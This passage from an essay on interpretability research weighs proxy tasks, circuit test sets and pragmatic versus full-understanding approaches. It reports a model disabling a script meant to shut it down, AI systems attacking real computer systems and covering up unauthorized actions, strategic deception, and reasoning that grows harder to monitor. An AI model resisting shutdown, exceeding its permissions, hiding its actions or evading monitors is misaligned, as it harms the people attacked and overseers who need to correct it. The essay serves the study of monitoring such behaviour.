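Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss real strategic deception.

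The best method may involve no interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its internals. AI agents that investigate models may not need interpretability either. In the project from Anthropic's fellows programme, agents that could read a model's activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that read only the transcript. If that holds generally, an agent could do well on a circuit test set and be no better at practical investigations than one that only reads transcripts.

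That result depends on how much the transcripts reveal, which may be decreasing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for a similar shift at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, so Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The other reason is the need to explain why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

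Anthropic's team once mainly tried to explain fully how a model's components work together. It now favours research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of how models think at other levels of detail. Lindsey seems to rely less on fixed tasks than the DeepMind team does. According to Nanda and colleagues, he finds such tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help during the research.

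The obvious way to score a monitor is to measure how much misbehaviour it catches that a reader of the model's written reasoning would miss. An investigation into why a model attacked a server is harder to score, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Investigators would first have to show that they can find the cause in cases where someone planted it. The reference circuits can provide some practice, but they are much simpler than such an incident.

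### The case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, argued that knowing the mechanism helps most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be honest or might only be pretending. He also expects general knowledge of how networks work to stay useful for later models, whereas a technique tuned to one of today's models may not.

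Hilton thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding extremely complicated models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If anyone is ever to understand a model with billions of parameters, understanding one with a few hundred should become easy first.

Hilton and the DeepMind team therefore disagree about whether small networks are worth studying. Hilton sees their size as an advantage because it makes an incomplete explanation easy to detect. He would presumably keep the small networks in a circuit test set and ask for more than the circuit. Knowing which head and MLP compute frac_prevs isn't enough to predict how often the trained network will be wrong, or on which inputs.

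Others object to judging any basic research by its usefulness. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another replies that nearly all progress comes in small steps, so anyone who thinks small steps can reduce the risk should usually prefer them. Each is probably right about some research, but neither comment helps much in deciding what to do about circuits.

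*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more specific complaint. Methods that look inside a model take extra effort and have to compete with methods that don't. Researchers keep the ones that beat simpler methods, whether or not they taught anyone anything about the model. A method that correctly explains half a mechanism might be an important step, yet perform worse than a well-written prompt and be abandoned. A test set of known circuits would at least show that the half was correct. This seems the best argument for keeping such tests alongside practical ones, as long as researchers don't mistake a good score for evidence that the method is already useful.

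The dispute also depends on how hard full understanding is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and earlier helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition in an image network called InceptionV1. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence, because the confusing neurons in the network's last layers came mostly from flaws in its design. After ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction (positive or negative) and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

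These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. He and Cammarata may disagree less than they appear to, because their percentages measure different things. A person can say what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to calculate how often the network will be right.

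Cammarata's colleagues have started to test the claim more formally. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have agents describe neurons and then check whether the descriptions can be used to recognise texts that activate a neuron, predict how strongly it will respond, and write new texts that activate it. These tests don't need an expert's explanation to compare against, because the neuron's activity shows whether a prediction was right. If these tests show that single neurons can be understood this way, the answer keys for circuits will need more detail. Most list whole heads and MLP layers, and the published IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs.
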